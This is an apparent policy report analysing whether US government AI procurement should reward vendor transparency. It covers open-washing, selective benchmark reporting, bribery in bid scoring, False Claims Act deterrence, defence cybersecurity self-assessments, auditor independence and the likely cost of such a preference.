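A vendor can fill in every field with text that is true but nearly useless. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) quote Meta's description of Llama 2's training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excludes data from Meta's own products or services. They think Meta worded it to limit its legal exposure. The description would satisfy a form that asked only whether the vendor had described its training data, as would the answers about "proprietary methods" in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets.

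A model card can disclose just as little. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared Llama 2 with BloomZ, a model from the research collaboration BigScience. BloomZ's card described the model's design and test results and linked to detailed papers on its data. Llama 2's card gave minimal detail, and none about training data.

Vendors can also choose which test results to publish. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticise companies that announce models in blog posts, with neat tables comparing the models to selected competitors on selected tests. Suppose five models are equally good and luck decides which one comes first on each test. A vendor that runs ten independent tests has an 89% chance of coming first on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It can then publish that result without misreporting any numbers.

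A document may also describe a different version of the product from the one being sold. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

The problem is harder to spot in products that use several models. Dingemanse (2025) examined Lumo, an AI assistant from the internet company Proton. Proton listed four models that Lumo used but didn't disclose how Lumo assigns questions to them. One of the four was a version of OLMo, which is among the best-documented models available. A vendor could submit OLMo's documentation for such a product even if another model handled most of the questions.

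### "Open" models that are only partly open

Open-washing means calling a model open while withholding most of the information about how its developer built it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 40 text generators and six image generators whose developers called them open. They scored each on 14 features, giving one point for open, half a point for partly open and none for closed. About a third of the text generators shared little beyond their weights. Models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all ranked low. A few non-commercial and academic projects came close to full openness.

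Whether a model counts as open depends heavily on which feature a buyer looks at. Almost half of the text generators qualify if open weights are enough, but only a handful qualify if the developer must disclose how it trained the model to follow instructions. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse therefore recommend judging many features separately, each by its degree of openness.

That makes open-washing harder, but a total score can still hide secrecy about training data. Only three of the 14 features mainly concern that data: the data for the original model, the data for later fine-tuning, and a datasheet describing them. With equal weights, a developer that kept all three secret could still score 11 out of 14. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby to give the most weight to the features that are easiest to satisfy, and they suggest that buyers who care about training data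 give it more weight.

A preference would give vendors more reason to open-wash, because the "open" label would be worth money. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse made the same argument about the EU's AI Act. The draft they examined excused openly licensed models from some documentation duties, so a company could release its weights under an open licence and avoid disclosing how it had made them.

The problem has persisted since 2024. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) reports that more people now use the accurate term "open weight", but that the meaning of "open source" AI is still unresolved and a proposed official definition failed to gain support. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers approved a document on shared language for AI openness, according to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026). Until such language becomes a standard, an agency that rewards "open" AI has to write its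 own definition. GSA wrote one for fully open models, and a developer that shares only its weights doesn't meet it.

The definition also has to apply to the product, not the company. In the August 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of the 2024 survey, Meta's speech recognition system Omnilingual ASR ranks far above Meta's Llama 3. If an agency gave credit for a developer's overall openness, a company could earn that credit with a well-documented research model and then sell the agency a closed one.

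### When officials inflate the scores

Somebody has to judge the quality of each bid, and a bidder can bribe that person. In *Competitive procurement with corruption*, Burguet and Che (2004) modelled a contest between two firms, one of which can offer a better deal. The buyer's score is quality minus price, both in dollars. An official can overstate one firm's quality by up to *m* and favours whichever firm offers the larger bribe, provided the inflated score would make that firm win. Only the winner pays its bribe.

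Let *Δ* be the stronger firm's advantage, meaning how much more value it can create than its rival. If *m* is no more than a third of *Δ*, the stronger firm always wins. If *m* is larger, the stronger firm wins with probability:

1/2 + *Δ*/(6*m*)

The stronger firm sometimes loses, even though it can afford the larger bribe. A firm that offers a larger bribe has to charge a higher price to pay for it. The weaker firm varies its offers unpredictably, sometimes combining a large bribe with a high price and sometimes a small bribe with a low price. The stronger firm can beat any one of these offers, but beating all of them at once would cost it too much, so it keeps its price up and accepts the risk of losing.

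With an advantage of $60,000, Burguet and Che's formulas give these results:

| How far the official can overstate quality | Stronger firm's chance of winning | Stronger firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $60,000 |
| $20,000 | 100% | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | 75% | $45,000 |
| $60,000 | 67% | $53,333 |
| $120,000 | 58% | $81,667 |

A slightly corrupt official can save the buyer money, because the stronger firm cuts its price to be sure of winning. As the official's power grows, the weaker firm wins the contract more often and both firms charge more. In the last row, even the stronger firm earns more than it would in an honest contest, so it has no financial reason to complain.

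Burguet and Che's remedy is to give quality less weight. If each dollar of quality counts for 50 cents in the score, an official who can overstate quality by $40,000 moves the score by only $20,000. The drawback is that the buyer gets lower quality. An honest buyer can also save money by favouring the weaker firm, but in their model a buyer that doesn't trust its officials should do less of this, because bribery does the most damage when the two firms are closely matched.

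For a transparency preference, *m* depends on how officials award the points. Anyone can check whether a vendor submitted ten documents, so an official could hardly inflate that score. An official who judges whether the documents are thorough could inflate the score a good deal without looking suspicious. Counting documents therefore gives a dishonest official less power, but it encourages vendors to write thin ones.

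In June 2025 an official at the US Agency for International Development and three company executives pleaded guilty to a decade-long bribery scheme involving more than $550 million in contracts, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Joni Ernst (2025). The Small Business Administration notes that several of the contractors belonged to the programme for disadvantaged businesses.

Score manipulation can leave traces. Qianmiao Chen studied scored government purchases and found that over two-thirds had only three bidders, the minimum for a valid contest. The winner's score was often far above the others, especially in these three-bidder contests. A wide gap could mean that one firm was much better, that an official had inflated the winner's score, or that the other bids were never serious.

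Bribery can also happen after the award. Burguet (2017) studied contractors who pay an inspector to misreport the quality of finished work. A vendor that had promised regular test reports could similarly bribe the official who checks them.

### Could AI vendors police one another?

Krasnokutskaya and Seim describe abuse of California's small-business preference in road contracts as rare. They attribute this to the state's strict limits on subcontracting, which make pass-throughs difficult, and to the project monitoring that enforces those limits. They also note that the state fines abusers and can bar them from future auctions, and that competitors have a reason to make sure only genuine small firms get the preference. However, they didn't measure how often abuse occurred, and a well-run front might have escaped detection.

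Road contractors can also watch each other unusually easily. The state posts the names of firms that have bought the plans for a project. Bidders often use the same subcontractors and negotiate with them until the deadline, so a contractor can hear who else is preparing a bid. Once work starts, anyone driving past can see whose trucks are there.

Private parties can help police federal set-asides, but it can take years. Both settlements over veterans' contracts that the Justice Department announced in June 2026 began with whistleblower lawsuits, according to Sidley's *June DOJ/SBA FCA Settlements Highlight Continued Focus on Contractor Compliance* (2026). One of the two whistleblowers in the Broadway case was an executive at a veteran-owned firm, though the Justice Department doesn't identify that firm as a competitor. The two received about $3.7 million between them, but they didn't sue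 until 2023, some six years after the scheme began.

AI vendors could check some of each other's claims. A competitor can rerun a published test if the vendor gives enough detail and sells access to the same version of the model. It can also download an "open" model and see what is missing. If a reseller claims to have information about the training data of the upstream model it builds on, other resellers that use the same model may know that the developer never gives it out.

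Competitors can't check a description of data they have never seen, or find out which version of a model an agency is using. They also can't challenge documents that a vendor gives the agency in confidence. A buyer that wants vendors to police one another therefore has another reason to prefer public disclosure.

Vendors might also choose not to report a rival's vague answers. A contractor that is genuinely a small business can remove a competitor by exposing a fake one, at no risk to itself, but an AI vendor that complains about a rival's answers invites the agency to reread its own answers. If every vendor has given vague answers, they all earn the credit, and none of them gains from a stricter reading. The vendor most likely to complain is one that has spent money on thorough documents and sees a rival get the same points for thin ones.

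So far, outsiders have done much of the work of challenging claims that AI is "open", with mixed results. Dingemanse reports that Mistral and other developers have switched from calling some models "open source" to calling them "open weights". When Dingemanse called Proton's Lumo the least open "open" assistant in the index, Proton replied that Lumo "isn't a model" and that it used open models. Dingemanse could find open code only for Lumo's web and mobile apps, and a year later Lumo was still at the bottom of the ranking.

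## What makes a false claim of transparency too risky to make?

A vendor that lies about an AI system loses money on average if the expected penalty is larger than the profit from the contracts the lie would win. US law can make the penalty very large, but the chance of getting caught has been low where governments relied on suppliers' own statements. An agency can raise that chance fairly cheaply for claims about a product's performance by running the product. Claims about where the training data came from are much harder to check.

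### The deterrence condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that potential offenders weigh what they would gain against the punishment they expect. Let *G* be a vendor's gain from a false claim, *p* the chance that the government catches the vendor and proves its case, and *L* the vendor's loss if that happens. The vendor has a financial reason to overclaim if:

*G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a false claim is worth $100,000 to a vendor and wins it a $500,000 contract. If the penalty is three times the contract's value, or $1.5 million, lying is profitable only if *p*, the chance of being caught, is below 100,000/1,500,000, or about 6.7%. To deter such claims, the government would need to catch more than one in fifteen of them.

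That figure depends heavily on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty | Vendor's loss | Detection needed to deter a $100,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the whole contract | $1,500,000 | 6.7% |
| A settlement at twice the contract | $1,000,000 | 10% |
| Three times the value of $50,000 of missing tests | $150,000 | 67% |
| Repayment of the gain | $100,000 | 100% |

Becker pointed out that a government can save money on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. This works badly against a small firm, because a start-up with $200,000 in assets can't pay a $1.5 million fine. To deter it, the government would have to catch it half the time. Losing the right to bid is a further penalty that would hurt a specialist far more than a frontier developer, though the developer might worry about what its commercial customers would think.

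### What the False Claims Act covers

The $1.5 million figure comes from the False Claims Act, the main US federal law against cheating the government on contracts. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement material to one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

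The government's damages may be much smaller than the contract price. If an agency received a working chatbot without the bias tests the vendor said it had run, a court might count only the value of the missing tests. If the government can show that the vendor won the contract by lying, it can argue for larger damages on the grounds that it would otherwise have paid the vendor nothing.

A false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment, or could influence it. In 2016, in a case about a mental health clinic with unlicensed staff, the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that minor breaches don't meet it. Calling a requirement material in the contract is relevant but not decisive, so OMB's instruction to label its AI requirements that way helps the government but doesn't guarantee that it would win. The Court also said that if the government keeps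 paying in full while it knows about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. An agency that discovers a false model card and keeps paying in full may therefore weaken its case.

Vague statements are even harder to punish. The government would struggle to prove "We test rigorously for bias" false because it could describe almost any amount of testing, whereas "Our tool wrongly flagged 2% of 5,000 valid claims in March" is either true or false. Vague wording doesn't always protect a vendor, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that liability depends on what the company believed. But proving what it believed usually takes internal emails or a witness.

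A transparency preference could make materiality easier to prove, because the scoring record would show how much the statement helped the vendor. An agency's records can also show that an unscored claim helped. *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, by the procurement lawyer Timm, describes a contract that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration awarded at a 15% price premium. The winner had said it would use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date, and the agency cited its AI goals to justify the higher price. If the statement had been a lie, the company would have struggled to argue that it didn't affect the award.

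The Act gives less protection when a reseller passes on information from its upstream developer, because the reseller may repeat a false description of the training data without knowing it is false. The developer can be liable if it knowingly caused the false claim, but the government would have to show that the developer knew how the reseller would use its description.

### How accurate were defence contractors' scores?

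Cybersecurity has the longest record of self-declared claims. US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must apply 110 security requirements. For years they only promised to do so when they submitted an offer. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) that nobody checked these promises before awarding a contract. A contractor could also comply by writing a plan to fix its shortcomings later, with no enforceable deadline.

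The DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, but its evidence was narrow. It selected 26 of 12,075 contractors, without drawing a statistical sample, and assessed nine of them.

From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves. A firm starts at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it hasn't met, so its score can fall as low as −203. The department estimated that working out the score would take half an hour and cost $49.54, assuming the firm already knew which requirements it hadn't met.

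The department also planned about 310 government assessments a year, enough to cover 0.8% of the 39,204 companies with relevant contracts. A score lasts three years, so even if the department never assessed the same company twice, it would check only 2.4% of them before their scores expired. That is well short of the 6.7% needed in the $100,000 example. Whistleblowers raise the odds of getting caught, but by an unknown amount.

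Those checks found some very wrong scores. LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors scored it at −170. The company agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* notes that the case began with the assessment, not a whistleblower. Another contractor paid $4.6 million to settle allegations that included false scores, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

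HaystackID's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* reports that the Justice Department won nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, worth more than $52 million in total. The average settlement, nearly $6 million, is large enough to frighten most firms. But nine cases are very few compared with the tens of thousands of companies that report scores, and not all nine involved defence contractors.

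Nobody has measured how many of the scores are false. PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program* reports that John Ellis, an official at the agency that carries out the assessments, said only 25% of the companies it had assessed over several years met the requirements. The other 75% had not necessarily lied, because a company that reported a score of 40, for example, had openly admitted that it fell short. The assessed companies may also have been better or worse than the rest.

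Many contractors did admit to poor results. In an annual survey described in Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026), the average self-reported score did not rise above zero until 2025, when it reached 33. One likely reason is that the 2020 rule required bidders to have a score on record but set no minimum, so they gained little directly by inflating it. A transparency preference would reward vendors for better answers, which would make them less likely to admit to poor results.

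The average score rose to 51 in 2026, while the share of contractors very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have improved their security and also learned how easily they could misjudge it, or some may have raised their scores without improving their security. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and CyberSheath, which commissioned it, sells help with compliance.

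### Outside checks and the July 2026 suspension

The Defense Department responded to unreliable self-scores with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under the version described in GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Most of those with sensitive defence information need an assessment by an accredited private assessor every three years, and government assessors check the companies with the most critical information. Between assessments, companies must affirm each year that they still comply.

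The outside check is expensive. Lazarus Alliance, a firm that sells compliance services, reproduces the official cost estimates:

| | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic self-assessment, every year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Self-assessment against all 110 requirements, every three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Private assessor's certification against the same requirements, every three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

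Bringing in the assessor adds about $67,000 to a small firm's costs, or $22,500 a year. A specialist AI vendor that gained $100,000 a year from disclosure could afford that, but one that gained $25,000 would spend nearly all of its gain on the assessor.

Private assessments were due to become a general requirement in November 2026. On 13 July the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that step. Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) cited the burden on small businesses and a shortage of assessors. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage. The department's *Class Deviation* (2026) then told contracting officers to remove or revise the certification requirements in new and existing contracts, while still allowing self-assessments.

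The security requirements remain in force, with self-assessments and a limited number of government checks. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a request for comments supported the pause. The assessors lose business from the pause, but they fairly asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. By late October a task force had set out short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns contractors that outside assessments could return at short notice.

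The suspension came before outside checks became compulsory, so there is no good measurement of what they would have achieved. Some contractors had already gone through one, and 63% of those in a survey reported by MeriTalk said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had hired outside help to prepare. The 63% is much better than the 25% Ellis described, and preparing for the assessor probably explains part of the difference. But firms that sought early certification were also likely to be the ones that expected to pass.

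### Green electronics and accessibility reports

Two civilian systems rely on cheaper checks. EPEAT is a register of computers and other electronics that meet environmental criteria, and many public buyers require or favour listed products. Manufacturers declare which criteria each product meets. Reviewers then examine selected products by asking for evidence or taking apart a unit bought on the open market. If a claim fails, the manufacturer has to correct it or lose the listing, and EPEAT publishes the result.

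A manufacturer therefore risks public embarrassment and lost sales even if no one sues. The checks also cost less than inspecting every product. But the failure rate in one round is weak evidence about the register as a whole, because the reviewers choose which criteria and products to examine.

Checking claims doesn't help much if the criterion is unclear. In 2012 EPEAT reviewed several very thin laptops, including an Apple MacBook Pro that critics considered almost impossible to repair or upgrade. All of them passed after EPEAT clarified what counted as upgradable and which tools an owner could reasonably use. The manufacturers' claims were true by those definitions, but a buyer who wanted a repairable laptop might have felt misled. A credit for "documented training data" could lead to a similar dispute over what counts as documented.

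Accessibility reports are closer to model cards. US federal agencies must generally buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and vendors describe their products on a standard template. For each requirement, such as making every function usable from the keyboard, the vendor states whether the product supports it fully, partly or not at all. Vendors usually complete the report themselves.

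In 2015, the librarian Laura DeLancey compared vendors' accessibility reports for library databases with automated scans and found that some of the vendors' answers were wrong. Automated scans catch only some accessibility problems, so the comparison can't give a complete error rate. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake by a salesperson who doesn't understand the requirement. Prosecution would be the wrong remedy for that, but an official could still catch the mistake with a short test, such as unplugging the mouse and trying to submit a form.

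### Testing an AI product before the award

Agencies can also run this kind of test on much of what an AI vendor might disclose. Suppose a vendor of fraud-screening software says its tool wrongly flags only 2% of valid benefit claims, when the true rate on the agency's cases is 5%. The agency runs the tool on 500 old claims that it knows to be valid. At the vendor's rate, the tool would wrongly flag about 10 of them, but the agency should see about 25.

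If the agency rejects the vendor's figure when it counts 18 or more wrong flags, an accurate vendor would fail by bad luck a little over 1% of the time, and the overclaiming vendor would fail about 94% of the time. The agency would then usually catch the lie before the vendor earns anything from it, so it doesn't need the False Claims Act to make lying unprofitable. With only 50 cases, the agency would expect one wrong flag from the accurate vendor and two or three from the overclaiming one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

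The work is manageable. If a caseworker needs 10 minutes to confirm that an old claim was valid, 500 claims take about 83 hours, and the agency can use the same set for every bidder as long as it keeps the cases secret. A gap between a vendor's figure and the agency's isn't proof of fraud, because the vendor may have tested a different population in good faith, but the agency can still use its own figure to compare the bids.

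OMB's memo M-25-22, as Timm quotes it, already requires civilian federal agencies to test proposed AI systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate proposals, so that they understand each system's capabilities and limitations. The Defense Department is exempt. A busy office could easily skip the test by deciding it isn't "practicable", and Timm argues that agencies have widely ignored the rules in OMB's memos on their own use of AI to evaluate bids.

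A test covers only the version the agency tried. Kirsten Davies, the defence official in charge of the CMMC review, made the same complaint about cybersecurity assessments, which check a company at a single moment even though threats change constantly. GSA's right to test a live system during the contract solves part of this problem.

### Claims about training data

An agency can't run a test that shows where a model's training data came from. It can sometimes prove that a particular document was in the data by getting the model to repeat long passages of it, but the document may have been in the data even if the model doesn't repeat them. Officials could ask to see licences and data inventories, but a vendor that wanted to hide a dataset would leave it out of the inventory.

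Other claims fall between these extremes:

| Vendor's claim | How an agency could check it | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the agency's own cases | Run the product on secret test cases | Needs enough cases with known answers |
| Results of earlier bias tests | Repeat the tests | Needs the vendor's method and the same version |
| Name of the upstream model | Ask the developer, or see the supply contract | The product may send questions to several models |
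| Prompt notice of changes | Repeat the agency's own tests during the contract | Impossible before the award |
| Origin of the training data | Inspect records or interview staff | Omissions are very hard to see |

For the last row, detection depends mostly on insiders. An engineer who knows that a description is false could earn between $225,000 and $450,000 from a $1.5 million recovery under the False Claims Act. That is a real incentive to report, but the engineer has to know what the company told the government, which is unlikely if the company made the statement to one agency in confidence. The process can also take years, as it did in the Broadway Electric case.

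If the chance of detection is only 2%, a false statement about training data that is worth $100,000 to the vendor has an expected penalty of $30,000, even with triple damages on the whole contract. Honest vendors would then lose contracts to dishonest ones. Kelly Fletcher, a defence official on the same panel as Ellis, made this point about cybersecurity, saying that letting contractors vouch for themselves puts those that spend money on security at a disadvantage to those that only say they have it.

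### Who pays the auditor?

An independent auditor could inspect training records in more depth than a purchasing official, and under a duty of confidentiality. In September 2026, California passed two laws to support this profession. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois had already required large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits.

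The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a state report that recommends going further by requiring independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. These efforts concern safety and compliance with state law, so a certificate wouldn't show a benefits office whether a vendor had reported its error rate correctly. The same auditors could presumably check procurement claims too.

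An auditor usually depends on the company it audits for its income. A vendor that can choose among auditors may avoid one known for failing companies, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Contractors under CMMC also hired and paid their own assessors, although an accreditation body and the government oversaw the assessors.

The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random selection of the measurements. Under these rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

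The experiment introduced these changes together, so it doesn't show how well each would work alone. A registry with independence standards, like California's, doesn't by itself change who picks or pays the auditor. An agency that accepted audit reports as proof of transparency could assign the auditors itself and charge vendors a standard fee. Repeating some of the audits would be harder for AI than for air pollution, because few people are qualified to examine a developer's training records, and the developer would have to let a second team see them.

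## Would a transparency preference make AI more expensive to buy?

A transparency preference would probably make AI more expensive to buy, though nobody has measured by how much. A rough calculation suggests that a 5% credit would add about 4% to the cost of a $400,000 purchase and less than 1% to a $10 million one, as long as it didn't drive away a strong vendor. The extra cost would come from higher bids by vendors that are more open, vendors' spending on documents, lost competition, and officials' time.

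### Paying more for a more open vendor

A 5% price credit can't make the government pay more than 5% above the best rival bid. If the credit changed the winner in one purchase out of 20, as California's small-business credit did, choosing higher bids would add at most 0.25% to prices on average, assuming firms bid as they would have without the credit.

A federal tradeoff has no such limit. GAO's *TechGlobal, Inc* (2026) decided a losing bidder's challenge to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) award that Timm described, an order for up to five years of IT support. Only women-owned small businesses could compete, and three did. NOAA rated TechGlobal "High Confidence" at a price of $4,214,129. It rated Reston Consulting Group at the "High End of High Confidence" and chose it at $4,884,604, 15.9% more. NOAA justified the premium by citing Reston's planned use of Google's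 Gemini and its detailed approach to keeping a cloud plan up to date.

TechGlobal objected that the solicitation never mentioned AI. GAO replied that an agency may consider an unlisted factor if it has a "clear nexus" with the listed criteria. GAO found that nexus because the solicitation required the contractor to maintain written procedures for the help desk, and NOAA expected Gemini to keep them current. GAO reviewed only whether NOAA's judgement was reasonable and followed the solicitation, so its decision isn't evidence that Gemini was worth the money.

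Although the case concerned a vendor's use of AI, the same test would presumably apply to its openness about AI. If a solicitation asks the contractor to monitor a model's accuracy, officials could probably give credit for good test reports without having announced a transparency factor. Credit for publishing training data unrelated to any listed task would be harder to justify.

Even where an unannounced preference is lawful, it's a poor way to get more disclosure. Vendors can't respond to a reward they don't know about, so the agency would pay extra for whatever the winner would have disclosed anyway.

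Other premiums have been larger. In May 2026 GAO let stand an award of nearly $81 million against a $67 million offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *USAID Closeout Task Order Worth $81 Million Withstands Protest* (2026). *GAO Denies Protest Of $122M NOAA Task Order* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports an award that cost $50 million more than a lower-rated offer. Officials can also refuse to pay a premium. On a data analytics order, they turned down a higher-rated quotation because it cost 26% more than its rival, according to GAO's decision. The higher-rated firm's protest also failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *FedTec Will Retain GSA's $34 Million Data Analytics Call Order* (2026).

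### What documentation costs

The evidence on documentation costs gives only a rough range, and it comes from rules that require more than a model card. In *Real EU AI Act Compliance Cost for a 5-Person Startup*, Jori (2026) estimates a first-year cost of €15,000 to €30,000 for a chatbot and €50,000 to more than €80,000 for a high-risk system like a hiring tool, with the latter range including an outside assessment. Jori's firm does this work for clients, so it has an interest in how companies budget for it.

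*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) cites a much higher range for FedRAMP, which approves the security of cloud services for federal use: $250,000 to several million dollars, then often more than $50,000 a year. But those figures come from a company that sells compliance software, and they cover security work as well as paperwork.

Estimates also depend on what vendors would have done anyway. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute over the cost of the EU's AI Act. The analyst Ben Mueller included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff left it out, saying most companies making AI systems already had one. Similarly, a vendor whose hospital customers already ask for test reports would spend very little extra to satisfy a government.

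How much of the cost reaches the government depends on when the vendor pays it. Suppose an agency wants $15,000 of testing on its own data, and every serious bidder offers it. Each bidder needs $15,000 more to make the contract worthwhile, so the price rises by about that much. A vendor has already paid for its model card when it bids, so the card may not raise prices at first. Prices rise later if vendors that can't recover such costs stop bidding.

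### Would vendors stop bidding?

Studies of road contracts found that the loss of bidders was the largest cost of a preference. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the evidence indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. The closest evidence is what industry groups told GSA in the summer of 2026 about the June draft of its AI clause, but their members would benefit from lighter terms.

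ACT, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, warned on 3 August that the draft would "price many small and micro businesses out of the federal LLM market entirely" and that prices would rise as a result. The same day, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. Will reported that some companies said they might have to sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. Neither ACT nor the Coalition estimated how many companies would leave or how far prices would rise.

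They objected to much besides disclosure. ACT's main worries included tests whose methods the government could keep secret and the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs. GSA has since capped that liability, but in October the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still told Will that parts of the final clause could make it harder for technology companies to take part. A transparency preference would probably drive away fewer vendors than these groups feared the clause would, because a vendor must accept a contract clause to get the work but could ignore a preference and still bid.

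The groups also suggested ways to make disclosure cheaper. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA in July to accept documents that companies already have, such as security audit reports. The Coalition proposed that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model developers and publish a list of those it accepts. One negotiation could then replace hundreds of attempts by resellers with no bargaining power.

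### Why small vendors could lose out

Documentation is mostly a fixed cost, so it burdens firms with few contracts the most. If a company spends $30,000 on documents and wins 100 contracts, it needs to recover $300 from each. A firm that wins only one contract has to recover all $30,000 from that contract, or 7.5% of a $400,000 price.

ACT says its typical member has fewer than 10 developers, no compliance staff and no in-house lawyer. It argues that even one review by outside lawyers can use up a meaningful share of such a firm's margin on a contract. PSC also warned that GSA's draft could burden small businesses disproportionately. Both groups have an interest in making these arguments, but the same legal bill does take a larger share of a smaller margin.

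A transparency preference can therefore cancel out a small-business preference in the same tender. Suppose each is a credit worth $20,000. A large firm bids $400,000 and a small one bids $415,000. With only the small-business credit, the small firm's bid counts as $395,000 and it wins. If the agency adds the transparency credit, the large firm can earn it with documents it already has:

| | Bid | Total credits | Bid counts as |
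|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm that discloses | $400,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 |
| Small firm that doesn't disclose | $415,000 | $20,000 | $395,000 |
| Small firm that recovers $30,000 of documentation costs from this contract | $445,000 | $40,000 | $405,000 |
| Small firm that spreads the $30,000 over ten contracts | $418,000 | $40,000 | $378,000 |

The small firm beats the large one only if it can spread the cost over at least seven contracts. That may be a lot to expect, since GSA reached its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

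A set-aside for small firms removes large rivals from the tender, but a small reseller would still depend on the model's developer for documents about it. The Coalition told GSA that major developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't write attestations for each customer's contract.

### What it costs the government to read and defend

Officials have to read what vendors disclose, and the evidence again suggests that this adds to the cost of buying AI but doesn't show by how much. The Coalition complained that the June draft would make contracting officers review lists of every AI model a contractor had available, including models it never used for the government. ACT argued that officials would have to review reports of many software changes a day without understanding the systems involved.

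If an official's time costs $100 an hour and each of three bidders' disclosures takes 15 hours to assess, assessing them costs $4,500. Preparing the 500 old benefit claims from the earlier testing example takes about 83 hours and adds $8,300. The total of $12,800 is 3.2% of a $400,000 purchase but 0.13% of a $10 million one.

A protest adds to the cost. TechGlobal learned on 20 February 2026 that it had lost, and GAO decided the case on 1 June, more than three months later. NOAA had to hand over its evaluation records and submit an explanation from the head of its evaluation team. Reston hired lawyers to help defend the award. GAO's decision doesn't give the cost of any of this work.

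NOAA won partly because its records, written before the protest, linked Gemini to a required task. PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* describes a case that an agency lost because it hadn't adequately explained why better-rated proposals justified a higher price. An agency that pays more for openness therefore needs to write down what the information will help it do. Writing only that transparency is important probably wouldn't be enough.

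### A rough total

The figures below give the amount for each of the four parts, assuming a 5% credit that changes the winner in one purchase out of 20. The documentation figure is based on the winner spending $15,000 to $30,000 on documentation, spreading that cost over ten contracts, and eventually passing all of it on to buyers.

| | Evidence | $400,000 purchase | $10 million purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
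| More expensive winner | Upper limit | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Documentation | Rough range | $1,500–$3,000 | $1,500–$3,000 |
| Lost bidders | Direction only | Higher | Higher |
| Reading and testing | Direction only; amount assumed | $12,800 | $12,800 |
| Total without lost bidders | | $15,300–$16,800 (about 4%) | $39,300–$40,800 (about 0.4%) |

The total leaves out the cost of bid protests and any change in what firms bid, and a change in bids could raise or lower the price. Most of the cost of the smaller purchase is officials' time, which an agency could cut by asking for fewer documents or sharing its assessments with other agencies.

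### Many vendors or only a few

The missing line for lost bidders could be larger than all the others, depending on how many vendors compete. Suppose each vendor's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $360,000 and $440,000. The vendors undercut each other until one is left, and the agency will pay at most $440,000. If one vendor, no stronger or weaker than the rest on average, stops bidding, the expected price changes as follows:

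| Vendors bidding | Price before one leaves | Price after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $374,545 | $376,000 | 0.4% |
| 3 | $400,000 | $413,333 | 3.3% |
| 2 | $413,333 | $440,000 | 6.5% |

A preference could drive away one of ten similar vendors and barely raise the buyer's costs. With only two or three vendors, losing one could double the cost of the programme or more, and losing the strongest would raise it further.

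AI purchases can resemble either end of the table. Many firms can build a chatbot on someone else's model, but only a few companies make frontier models. Even ordinary IT work can attract few bidders. The TechGlobal order and the data analytics order each drew only three.

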